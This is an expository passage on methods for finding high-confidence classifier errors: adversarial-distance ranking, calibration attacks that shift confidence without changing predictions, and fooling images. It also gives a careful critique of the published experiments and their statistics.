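Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, give a theorem that links the SDR to calibration. If the expected SDR of a random sample is greater than one, then the classifier is overconfident for at least one confidence level z, meaning that predictions with confidence z are correct with probability less than z.

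They assume that a(z) is at least z everywhere and try to prove that the expected SDR is then at most one. But they replace the expectation of a ratio with a ratio of expectations, and these can differ. Suppose a sample always contains 2 errors, and its confidence values are equally likely to imply 1 error or 3. The average ratio of actual to implied errors is about 1.33, while the ratio of the averages is 1.

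The theorem is still true, and fixing the confidence values first repairs the proof.

1. Take the confidences z₁ to z_B of the B sampled predictions as given. The denominator of the SDR is now a constant.
2. Because the sample is random, prediction i is wrong with probability 1 − a(zᵢ). The expected SDR, given these confidences, is therefore Σᵢ (1 − a(zᵢ)) / Σᵢ (1 − zᵢ).
3. If a(z) is at least z everywhere, each term in the numerator is no larger than the matching term in the denominator, so this value is at most one.
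4. The same is true for every possible list of confidences, so the average over all lists is also at most one.

If the expected SDR is above one, the assumption is therefore false. The repaired argument holds for any sample size, although the published theorem requires a "sufficiently large" sample.

Random sampling matters in step 2 because, among predictions with equal confidence, a useful search tends to select those that are more likely to be wrong. Selecting predictions by confidence alone would do no harm, since a prediction at confidence z would still be correct with probability a(z).

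In the earlier example of groups A and B, the classifier is calibrated overall, but its confidence of 0.8 is too high for B. A search that picks only members of B finds errors in 35% of them instead of the 20% implied by the confidence, so its expected SDR is 1.75. Bennette and colleagues acknowledge that their search almost certainly violates the sampling assumption, so a high SDR from it doesn't prove overconfidence in the theorem's sense. It is still evidence of a miscalibrated region, which is usually what the searcher wants to find.

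### How adversarial distance ranks predictions

The search by Bennette and colleagues builds on two earlier findings about image classifiers. Some images need much less change than others before the predicted class flips. Classifiers also rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but have little to do with how people see the task and are easily destroyed by small perturbations. The researchers reasoned that a confident prediction based on such features should flip unusually easily and be wrong more often than its confidence implies.

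Their method compares the change each image needs with the change that is usual at the same confidence.

1. Run the classifier on every image in the pool and record its prediction and confidence.
2. For each image, find a nearby version that receives a different prediction. The researchers use the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered version that already has a different prediction, for instance the image with strong random noise. It then takes random steps that bring the altered version closer to the original while the prediction stays different.
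3. Measure the mean absolute difference between the pixels of the two versions.
4. Plot this difference against confidence for all the images and fit a LOESS curve, a smooth line made from many local regressions. The height of the curve, F(z), is the usual change at confidence z.
5. Subtract the usual change from the change this image needed. The result is its adversarial distance.
6. Get true labels from the oracle, starting with the lowest adversarial distance, until the labels run out.

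With x′ for the altered version of x, the score in step 5 is

AdvDist(x) = mean |x − x′| − F(z)

Suppose images with confidence 0.9 usually flip after an average change of 4 steps on the 0 to 255 colour scale. An image that flips after an average change of 1 has an adversarial distance of −3, and one that needs 6 has a distance of +2. The oracle would label the first image well before the second. (The curve that the researchers show uses the logarithm of the change, so there the distance reflects the ratio between the actual and usual change.)

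With the curve, the ranking favours images on which the classifier's confidence is high but drops steeply nearby. Otherwise, it would mostly pick low-confidence predictions, which tend to lie close to the boundary between classes. A classifier is expected to get many of these wrong.

The method gives no useful ranking if the classifier is linear. In a two-class linear model, the smallest change that flips a prediction and the prediction's confidence both depend only on its log-odds. Predictions with equal confidence therefore need equally large changes, and every adversarial distance is zero apart from measurement error. The ranking can be informative only if confidence changes more steeply around some inputs than others.

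The method uses the altered images only to measure fragility. The oracle labels the original images, which are real images from the pool, so the method doesn't need to assume that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. The researchers did not check whether the altered images looked the same to a person. In a two-class task, flipping a wrong prediction makes it correct.

The ranking also uses no labels, so the oracle's answers cannot influence which predictions it checks, whereas in the searches described earlier each answer affects the next choice. The method needs a lot of computing time, because the attack has to query the classifier many times for every image in the pool. Since the attack is a random walk, it gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would flip a prediction, and an image can look more robust than it is if the walk stops too early.

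### The 2020 experiments on images

Bennette and colleagues tested the method on three two-class image tasks, with a different source of high-confidence errors in each.

| Dataset | Task | Source of errors | Predictions searched | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle13 | Cat or dog | No black cats in the training images | Cat | 81% | 81% |
| CelebA | Male or female face | Colour images in training, greyscale in testing | Male | 98% | 81% |
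| UT-Zap50K | Shoe or other footwear | Training for 75 passes through the data, where 25 were adequate | Not shoe | 98% | 94% |

For each dataset they trained one network with eight convolutional layers. They corrected its confidence by temperature scaling on validation data, to make sure that any errors reflected more than general overconfidence. They then simulated 1,000 searches per dataset and method. For each search they drew 2,000 test images that the classifier had assigned to the critical class with confidence above 0.65, and used the method to choose 50 to label. The alternatives were the methods of Lakkaraju and colleagues and of Bansal and Weld, labelling the least confident predictions first, and labelling at random.

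The adversarial distance search had the highest average SDR on all three datasets. The other methods, including random labelling, stayed near 1 on Kaggle13 and UT-Zap50K and reached nearly 2 on CelebA. A random SDR of nearly 2 is a sign of broad overconfidence, which a reliability diagram reveals without any search. (In one passage the paper names UT-Zap50K as the very overconfident dataset, but the random SDR and the 17-point drop in accuracy both point to CelebA.)

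Kaggle13's reliability diagram showed very little overconfidence. Yet after 20 labels, the adversarial distance search had found about four times as many errors as the confidence values implied, while the other methods had found almost exactly the implied number. After 50 labels, the adversarial search's total was still more than twice the implied number.

These results are compatible with the reliability diagram. The first 20 choices from a pool of 2,000 are the 1% of predictions with the lowest adversarial distance. If that 1% contains four times as many errors as its confidence implies, the overall error count still matches the implied count when the other 99% contains about 3% fewer errors than implied. At confidence 0.9, an SDR of 4 is a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, which adds at most 0.003 to the ECE if it affects 1% of predictions. Random labelling would take about 2,000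 labels to include 20 predictions from that 1%.

The comparison with random labelling is the fairest in the study because both methods picked predictions with similar confidence. The adversarial distance search found more errors than random labelling. Bansal and Weld's search and the least-confident-first search found even more, but only because they picked predictions with lower confidence, where errors are common.

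The evidence is weaker than the number of runs makes it look. Each dataset had only one trained classifier, and the 1,000 pools for Kaggle13 all came from the same 12,500 test images. The lowest-ranked 1% of those is at most about 125 images, and the early labels in every run came mostly from them. Averaging over many runs removes the luck of drawing a particular pool, but it cannot show whether the result would hold for another classifier or another set of images.

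The search also found errors at a lower rate as it went on. On Kaggle13, if average confidence stayed the same and the SDR fell from 4 after 20 labels to 2 after 50, the search found only about 0.7 times as many errors in the last 30 labels as the classifier's confidence implied. If the final SDR were 2.5, it would have found 1.5 times as many. In both cases, most of the errors beyond the implied number came from the first 20 labels. Bennette and colleagues suggest using the early errors to start a different search that learns from labels, such as one that uses a model to predict which other predictions are wrong.

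### The errors the image search found

On Kaggle13, the errors were generally dogs with light fur or against a light background. The researchers used LIME, a tool that estimates which patches of an image matter most to a prediction, and found that light patches were the strongest evidence for "cat". This matches the training data, which contained no black cats. The search didn't find black cats that the classifier mistook for dogs, because it looked only at images the classifier had labelled as cats.

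Bennette and colleagues also measured the spread of each search's choices as the average distance from each image in the pool to the nearest image chosen for labelling. All the methods scored about the same, which suggests that the adversarial distance search did not get stuck in one small area. But they computed these distances from pixel values, which can differ greatly between pictures of two dogs with light fur. The score shows that the chosen pictures looked different from one another, but their errors still seem to have had a common cause.

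The paper attributes the ranking's success to contradictory features in the images. One wrongly classified picture contained a light-coloured hand, which seemed to push the prediction towards "cat", and a dog's dark nose. After a small perturbation, the classifier predicted "dog", and LIME highlighted the nose. When an image contains good evidence for its true class, a small change can be enough to switch the prediction to that class, and the original confidence was probably too high. This explanation fits the examples, but it is based on only a handful of pictures, and the researchers did not test it separately.

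### The 2021 version for text and tabular data

The Boundary Attack works only on images. In a follow-up paper, *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) replaced it with an attack that works on any data with numerical features. The new attack uses gradients from a surrogate model, a neural network that approximates the classifier's confidence.

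To build the surrogate, the researchers generated 50,000 artificial inputs spread evenly over the range of each feature. They recorded the classifier's confidence in the critical class for each input and trained a five-layer network to reproduce these values. To attack an input, they used the surrogate's gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each feature, took a small step, and repeated this until the original classifier's prediction changed. The rest of the method is the same, except that it uses the mean change per feature instead of per pixel.

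They tested this version on support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For each of three datasets, they deliberately biased the training data, then ran 100 simulated searches, each with a pool of 250 predictions and 50 labels. They compared the method with random labelling and the three searches by Lakkaraju and colleagues, Bansal and Weld, and Maurer and Bennette.

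The first dataset, Pang04, contains sentences from film reviews and plot summaries, which the classifier labels as subjective or objective. The training data had too few objective sentences, and the search looked for sentences wrongly labelled as subjective. As on Kaggle13, the reliability diagram showed little or no overconfidence, but this time the adversarial distance search reached an SDR of only about 1. The researchers conclude that the classifier behaves well on this class. They may be right, but the surrogate explained only 86% of the variation in the classifier's confidence, compared with 99% on the other datasets, so the search could have missed a region that a better attack would find.

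All the other searches on Pang04, including random labelling, had an SDR below 1, so the classifier seems to have been underconfident on this class overall. Adversarial distance still found more errors than random labelling, relative to the number implied by the classifier's confidence. An SDR of 1 can therefore indicate a useful ranking if random labelling gives a lower SDR.

The task in the second dataset, Phoneme, is to classify speech sounds as nasal or oral. The researchers biased the training data by including only oral sounds with positive values of one feature. The adversarial distance search quickly reached an SDR of about 2 and stayed there, while most of the alternatives were at 1 or slightly above. The search by Maurer and Bennette also reached 2 but needed more labels, because it has to find an error before its model can learn what errors look like.

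The third dataset, Yeast, had 150 training examples and two features, and the classifier was strongly overconfident at high confidence levels. Every search had an SDR above 1, and the adversarial distance search had the highest, although its SDR fell as it used more labels. The test set contained only 490 examples, so each pool of 250 included more than half of the predictions that could qualify. The 100 runs were therefore far from independent.

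The Yeast result is hard to attribute to fragility because the classifier was linear. If its confidence depends only on the distance to the boundary, as is standard, inputs with equal confidence should need equally large changes to cross it. Any differences in adversarial distance would then come from the attack's step size, errors in the surrogate, or a poor fit of the LOESS curve. The ranking may have favoured the highest confidence levels, where the classifier was most overconfident and each error raises the SDR most.

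The reported accuracies are 98% in training and 81% in testing for Pang04, and 81% in both for Phoneme. The 2020 paper gives exactly the same figures for validation and testing on CelebA and Kaggle13, which suggests a copying error. The SDR results do not depend on these accuracies.

### Conditions the experiments did not cover

In all six datasets, the researchers had created the classifier's weakness themselves. This is a reasonable way to start, since a search that can't find a planted weakness is unlikely to find an unknown one. But a biased training set or too much training may produce errors that are unusually easy to find by looking for fragile predictions. If every training image of a certain kind had the wrong label, the classifier could learn the wrong answer so thoroughly that it might take a large perturbation to change its prediction. Such errors would rank near the bottom of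 the list of predictions to check.

Neither study included an adversarially trained classifier, which learns from perturbed inputs so that its predictions are harder to flip. Reviewers of the 2021 paper asked about classifiers that defend against attacks, and Bennette and colleagues replied that they had no time to run the analysis. Adversarial training might remove the differences in fragility that the ranking depends on, or it might make the remaining fragile predictions stand out more.

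The 2021 surrogate is also likely to work less well on data with many features, as the researchers expect, because 50,000 points that densely cover two features are sparse across ten. For images or text, they suggest training the surrogate on real unlabelled inputs or using an attack designed for that data type.

Overlapping teams ran both studies, using classifiers that are small by current standards. The FALCON-Discover ranking by Cenacchi and colleagues, which uses sensitivity to blending as one of its signals, gives some indirect support to the idea that fragility can indicate confident errors. But it doesn't compare sensitivity with the usual level at the same confidence, so it is not a replication.

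The results would also need to be read differently for some newer image classifiers, because Hekler and colleagues found several of them underconfident. For an underconfident classifier, even random labelling should give an SDR below 1, so a region could have far more errors than the rest of the pool and still have an SDR of only 1. A searcher should therefore use some of the labels on a random sample and compare its SDR with the SDR from the search.

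## Perturbing inputs to move confidence without changing the label

Bennette and colleagues perturbed each image until its predicted class flipped, and used the size of the change to decide which original images to label. A calibration attack stops short of the flip. It perturbs an input to change the classifier's confidence as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. With F(x) for the predicted class and z(x) for the confidence, an attack that lowers confidence solves

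minimise z(x + γ) subject to ‖γ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + γ) = F(x)

An attack that raises confidence maximises z(x + γ) under the same constraints.

If a perturbation changes neither the predicted class nor the true label, accuracy stays the same, so any change in the ECE comes from the confidence values alone. An attack that flips predictions changes accuracy and confidence together, which makes its effect on calibration harder to interpret. A calibration attack can also work with smaller perturbations, since it doesn't have to push the input across a class boundary.

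### The first attack, on ImageNet classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) published the first attack of this kind in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. The attack perturbs each image to try to make a classifier more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones, so the attacker needs the true labels.

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the image, and keep only its sign for each colour value.
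2. Compare the prediction with the true label. If the prediction is right, move every colour value by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every value by ε in the direction that raises confidence.
3. Run the classifier on the result. If the predicted class is the same, keep the perturbed image.
4. Otherwise, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, keep the original image.

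They tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet but did not report the ECE. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which reflects how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. This area is the average of the error rates among the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on through all the predictions. If a classifier makes four predictions and gets one wrong, its accuracy is 75% regardless of how confident it was in the mistake. If the mistake has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52.

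EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, started with an accuracy of 77.67% and an area of 0.069. With white-box access and a budget of 0.005 on a colour scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale), the attack raised the area to 0.553 without changing accuracy. The worst possible area for a classifier with error rate e is e(1 + ln(1/e)), which is about 0.558 here, so the attack had reversed the ranking almost completely. A user who kept only the most confident 20% of predictions would have kept almost nothing but errors.

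A budget ten times smaller still raised the area to 0.292. That budget is about an eighth of one colour step, so an ordinary image file, which stores only whole steps, could not hold the perturbation. The result is therefore better evidence of how steeply the network's confidence can change than of how the network would handle images that someone might send it.

For black-box tests, Galil and El-Yaniv took gradients from ten substitute ResNet-50 networks and used only the predicted class from the target network. At a budget of 0.005, the area for a ResNet-50 target rose from 0.070 to 0.437. For four targets with other architectures, it started between 0.067 and 0.090 and rose to between 0.185 and 0.237. The substitutes probably worked best on the ResNet-50 because they shared its architecture.

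More elaborate confidence estimates were vulnerable too. Averaging the outputs of ten ResNet-50 networks halved the area at the smaller white-box budget, from 0.269 for a single network to 0.134, but helped little at the larger one (0.511 compared with 0.555). SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to select which predictions to withhold. Attacking its ordinary class probabilities raised the error rate among the predictions it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%, while attacking the selecting output directly raised it to 7.72%.

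Adversarial training also helped only at a small budget. At a budget of 0.0005, an adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 reached an area of 0.145, about half the value for the standard version. At 0.005, it reached 0.570, slightly above the standard version's value. The researchers suggest that standard adversarial training concentrates on perturbations large enough to flip a prediction, so it gives little protection against smaller ones.

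The attack is limited because it takes only one step per image. In one test on MobileNetV2, another small network, raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.05 weakened the attack, reducing the area from 0.624 to 0.445. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect search would do at least as well with it. A single long step can overshoot because the gradient gives the right direction only close to the original image.

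### Four objectives

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured the ECE directly and distinguished between an attacker's possible goals. In what follows, k is the predicted class, p_j is the probability of class j, and K is the number of classes. Their four attacks all leave k unchanged.

- The underconfidence attack minimises p_k − max p_j over the other classes j, which is the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up.
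- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p_k.
- The maximum miscalibration attack runs the overconfidence attack on wrong predictions and the underconfidence attack on right ones.
- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each input, then runs whichever of the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks moves the confidence towards it.

Only the maximum miscalibration attack needs true labels. It has the same goal as the attack by Galil and El-Yaniv.

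The main experiments used the Square Attack, a black-box method that changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image. Obadinma and colleagues kept a change only if it improved the objective and left the predicted class the same. The search ended when the objective fell below 0.01 or after 1,000 iterations. The budget was 0.05 in the maximum norm, so each colour value could change by up to about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. This is ten times the largest white-box budget for EfficientNet-B0 above.

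### The largest possible ECE

The maximum miscalibration attack has a ceiling that depends only on the accuracy q and the number of classes K. Each prediction contributes a gap between its confidence and its correctness (1 or 0). For a wrong prediction, the gap is largest when confidence is 1, where it equals 1. For a right prediction, it is largest when confidence is as low as possible. The predicted class has the highest probability of the K classes, so its probability can't be lower than 1/K, and the gap can't exceed 1 − 1/K. Averaging over both groups gives

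maximum ECE = (1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

The ECE can't exceed this average, because binning lets gaps of opposite sign cancel but never increases the total gap. The ECE reaches this upper bound when all the wrong predictions are in a bin at confidence 1 and all the right ones are in a bin at confidence 1/K.

A ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 0.881 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has a ceiling of 1 − 0.881/100 = 0.991. The attack reached 0.606. With 100 classes, the ceiling is between 0.99 and 1 for any accuracy, so it gives almost no information about a particular classifier. It also doesn't account for the perturbation budget. Bounding what an attack could do within a given budget requires certificates, which are much harder to compute.

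The attack's objective probably contributes more to the shortfall than the limited number of iterations, the cause Obadinma and colleagues give. The underconfidence attack stops once the top two classes are within 0.01 of each other, which happens at a confidence of about 0.5 if those two classes hold all the probability. If every right prediction ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ECE would be 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 = 0.56, not far from 0.606. The reported average confidence after the attack, 0.502, also fits this explanation, because the right predictions would have averaged about 0.43 if the wrong ones were near 1. The researchers also found that running the attack for more than 500 iterations added little. An attack that minimised p_k would not have to stop at a tie between two classes.

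### ECE before and after the attacks

Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT) using 500 test images from each of CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They averaged results over three trained copies of each model. The ECE values, computed with fifteen bins, were as follows.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
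|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

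The underconfidence attack uses no labels but does nearly as well as the maximum attack. These classifiers are right so often that the two attacks do the same thing to almost every image.

The overconfidence attack lowers the ECE in four of the six rows and barely raises it in the others. If every prediction had confidence 1, the ECE would equal the error rate, which is at most 12% here. The ViT on CIFAR-100 was underconfident before the attack, with an average confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.935. Raising its confidence to 0.974 improved its calibration on average. But the attack also raises confidence in wrong predictions, so someone who relies on low confidence to catch mistakes could be worse off even though the ECE has fallen.

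The figures for the random attack look too high. A classifier with 88.1% accuracy and confidence spread evenly from 0.01 to 1, regardless of correctness, would have an ECE of about 0.39, well below the 0.558 reported for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The published algorithm stops a search early only if the confidence exactly equals its target, which will rarely happen, or if the underlying objective falls below 0.01, which can be far past the target. Many searches probably overshot their targets, pushing confident predictions down and unconfident ones up. Unconfident predictions are wrong more often, so this would have some of the same effect as the maximum attack.

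A white-box version did worse than the black-box one on most datasets. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet-50's ECE to only 0.187 with the maximum objective. Obadinma and colleagues explain that the most effective gradient steps tend to flip the predicted class, which the attack forbids. To avoid such flips, they randomly discarded most of each update when lowering confidence and about a fifth when raising it. They also ran only ten steps. A white-box search that finds little miscalibration is therefore good evidence of stable confidence only if the method is suited to keeping the label fixed.

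### The cost of lowering and raising confidence

On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack needed an average of 74 queries per image for the ResNet-50 and 119 for the ViT. On Caltech-101, it needed about 330 for each model. The overconfidence attack on the ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 averaged only 16 queries, with a median of one, because many images already had a confidence above 0.99 and the search stopped at once. These low counts therefore don't show that raising confidence is easy.

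For a fairer comparison, the researchers picked images with confidence within one point of 80% or 90% and tried to change each image's confidence by ten points. Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and starting level. The averages for CIFAR-100 were as follows.

| Model | Starting confidence | Queries to lower it by 10 points | Queries to raise it by 10 points |
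|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| ViT | 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| ViT | 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

Some of the difference comes from the probability scale. Lowering confidence from 80% to 70% changes the log-odds by 0.54, while raising it to 90% changes them by 0.81, which is 1.5 times as much. The ResNet-50's query counts at 80% have the same ratio. A ten-point rise from 90% would mean complete certainty, which requires infinite log-odds, and the ViT's average confidence reached only 97.1%.

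The scale does not explain why attacks on the ViT needed more than six times as many queries to raise confidence from 80% as to lower it. One possible reason is that an attacker can lower confidence by making any one of the other 99 classes more probable, but has to make all the likely alternatives less probable to raise it.

### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Emde and colleagues generalised the attack by Galil and El-Yaniv to a family with two parameters, a sign s and a target class t:

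maximise s · L(f(x + γ), t) subject to ‖γ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + γ) = F(x)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to class t, which is either the true class or the predicted class. The attack lowers this probability when s = +1 and raises it when s = −1.

Lowering the true class's probability, which is close to the 2021 attack, reduces confidence in right predictions and can increase it in wrong ones by freeing probability for the predicted class. Raising the true class's probability does the opposite and tends to make confidence more informative. The two attacks on the predicted class need no labels. One lowers confidence on every image and the other raises it, whether or not the prediction is right.

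Emde and colleagues took up to 100 gradient steps per image and stopped if the predicted class changed. They tested a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. They computed calibration error, given here in per cent, using bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
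|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the true class | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the true class | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the predicted class | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| Raise the predicted class | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |

Lowering the probability of the true class on ImageNet has the largest effect. About half of that effect depends on knowing the true labels, since the better of the two label-free attacks reached a calibration error of 25.17%. Raising the probability of the predicted class gave 23.72%, which is close to the limit. Galil and El-Yaniv measured an accuracy of 76.01% for the standard pretrained ResNet-50, so complete confidence in every prediction would give a calibration error of about 24%.

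Adversarial training made the confidence much harder to move. On ImageNet, the worst attack added 4.5 points to the calibration error of the adversarially trained network and 43.5 points to that of the standard one. But the adversarially trained networks were worse calibrated before any attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a higher calibration error without an attack (20.69%) than the standard network had under the worst one (18.79%). Raising the confidence of the adversarially trained networks greatly reduced their calibration error, so both seem to have been underconfident.

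On ImageNet with a budget of 3/255, the attack that lowers confidence in the true class gave the standard network a calibration error of 46.92%, slightly less than at 2/255. The attack maximises the loss on each image, which does not guarantee the highest calibration error, so the figures in the table are not necessarily the worst possible within their budgets.

### Larger and newer models

Obadinma and colleagues repeated their tests on larger networks and on Swin Transformers. The maximum attack raised the ECE of the largest Swin model on CIFAR-100 from 0.026 to 0.461, and that of a large ViT from 0.037 to 0.531. Model size had no consistent effect on ECE after the attack, although larger models generally took more queries to attack. Training data with very uneven class sizes made both the ResNet-50 and the ViT easier to miscalibrate.

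The researchers also tested other classifiers on images perturbed to lower the ViT's confidence. The black-box version of the attack raised a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.051 to 0.104. The white-box version made an ensemble that averages the ViT and the ResNet-50 much less accurate, but raised its ECE only from 0.028 to 0.048. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen from at least 0.892 to between 0.589 and 0.685. The attack kept the ViT's predictions fixed but not the ensemble's, and the ECE stayed low because the ensemble's accuracy fell along with its confidence.

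None of these three groups attacked ConvNeXt or EVA, two of the newer architectures that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a more recent attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. The attack perturbs the image without changing a single character of the model's answer. None of the confidence measures tested remained both informative and robust. The attack does not cover methods that estimate uncertainty by comparing several sampled answers, but the result suggests that the weakness extends beyond older image classifiers.

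### The effect of sorting predictions by their true labels

A maximum attack can produce a large ECE even if the classifier was perfectly calibrated and its confidence hardly moved. The attack uses the true labels to move confidence in one direction for correct predictions and the other for wrong ones, so the new confidence values contain information about the labels. The ECE after the attack is therefore not a measure of the classifier's original calibration error.

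Suppose a calibrated classifier gives confidence 0.8 to 1,000 images and is right on 800 of them. An attacker with the true labels raises the confidence of the 200 wrong predictions to 0.801 and lowers that of the 800 right ones to 0.799. With fifteen equal bins, 0.8 is the edge between two bins, so the wrong predictions are now in one bin and the right ones in another. The ECE is

0.2 × 0.801 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.799) = 0.321

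The expected calibration error (ECE) was zero before the attack, and no confidence value changed by more than 0.001. An attacker without labels would produce an ECE of 0.001 by moving every confidence value by 0.001 in the same direction.

Real attacks move confidence much further than this. The underconfidence attack lowered the ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465. An ECE of 0.606 or 47.23% shows that small perturbations can make confidence useless to someone who faces an informed attacker, but it does not mean that confidence was wrong by that much on the original images. The average change per image is a clearer measure of how far confidence can move than the ECE, and it requires no labels.

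### An inference that needs no labels

A large change in confidence can also reveal an error without any labels, if the perturbation leaves the true class probability unchanged. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to a class at the original input x, and f(x′) the probability it gives to the same class at the perturbed input x′. Write g for the size of the difference between them, and η for the true probability of the class, which is assumed to be the same at both inputs. The distances from η to f(x) and to f(x′) must together be at least as large as the distance between f(x) and f(x′):

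|f(x) − η| + |f(x′) − η| ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)| = g

The model's errors at the two inputs add up to at least g, so at least one of them is at least g/2.

For example, if an attack lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.46, then g is 0.46 and the model is wrong by at least 0.23 on at least one of the two images. We can't tell which from this argument, because it depends on the true probability. If the true probability is 0.92, the model is right about the original image and wrong by 0.46 about the perturbed one. If it is 0.46, the reverse is true. If it is 0.69, the model is wrong by 0.23 on both.

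A searcher can get a larger g by comparing two perturbed versions of an image, one that lowers the confidence and one that raises it. The ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 0.465 after the underconfidence attack and 0.996 after the overconfidence attack. If Obadinma and colleagues used the same 500 images for both attacks, the average difference is at least 0.531. If the true probabilities also did not change, the model's larger error on each pair of perturbed images averages at least about 0.27. This is compatible with an ECE of 0.052 on the original images, because the errors may occur only on perturbed images, which the test set doesn't contain.

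The premise can fail because the perturbation may change real evidence. Altering a few pixels can turn an ambiguous handwritten 3 into a likely 8, and a faint shadow on a scan may be what a doctor looks for. In tabular data, a small numerical change can matter, such as one missed loan payment instead of none. If the true probability changes by at most d, the guaranteed error shrinks to (g − d)/2, which is 0.18 when g is 0.46 and d is 0.1.

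The premise also fails if the attacker uses the true label to choose the perturbation. In the example with 1,000 images, every prediction that the attacker moved to 0.801 is wrong, so the true probability of the predicted class among those images is 0, not 0.8. The g/2 argument therefore applies to the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, which don't use the true labels, but not to the maximum attack.

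The perturbed image may also be one that would never occur naturally, in which case the data distribution does not define a true probability for it. Someone then has to define that probability through a labelling procedure, for instance as the share of doctors who would give a certain diagnosis, and assume that it is the same for both images. A label oracle could test this assumption on a sample of original and perturbed pairs.

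When the true class is certain, the inference holds but adds little, because any confidence below 1 can be identified as an error without a search. A large g still shows that the model's confidence depends on details irrelevant to the answer.

A failed search proves much less, because a better search might have found a larger g. Only a certificate can put an upper bound on g. *CalCErt* (2026) derives such a bound on confidence changes for medical image classifiers. Even a g of zero would not show that the confidence is right, since a classifier that gives 0.5 to every picture of a cat or dog has confidence that never changes.

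## Searching for high confidence far from the training data

Calibration attacks start from a real image and stay close to it. A search can also start from random noise, a blank image or a picture of something unrelated, and look for the input with the highest confidence:

maximise maxₖ pₖ(x) over all valid inputs x

Here pₖ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. The searcher doesn't need true labels, but has to assume that no class fits the final input. If that assumption holds, every confident prediction the search finds is an error.

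### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated "fooling images", which people could not recognise but classifiers labelled with near certainty. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs.

1. Start with random images, and keep an archive of the best image so far for each class.
2. Pick an image from the archive and change it at random.
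3. Run the classifier on the result. If its probability for any class is higher than that of the archived image, replace the archived image.
4. Repeat for many generations.

They represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel's values change independently, so the images look like static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces patterns with symmetry and repetition. They targeted LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

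| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The figure for static on AlexNet is low mostly because the search was weak. Evolution still found static images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. When Nguyen and colleagues searched with gradients instead, starting from the average ImageNet picture, they reached 99.99% confidence with images that were still mostly unrecognisable.

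The images often contained a few features of the predicted class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish. A classifier only has to learn what separates its classes, so a few such features can be enough for high confidence. Some of the images resembled their class once a viewer knew the label, so it is less safe to assume that no class fits them.

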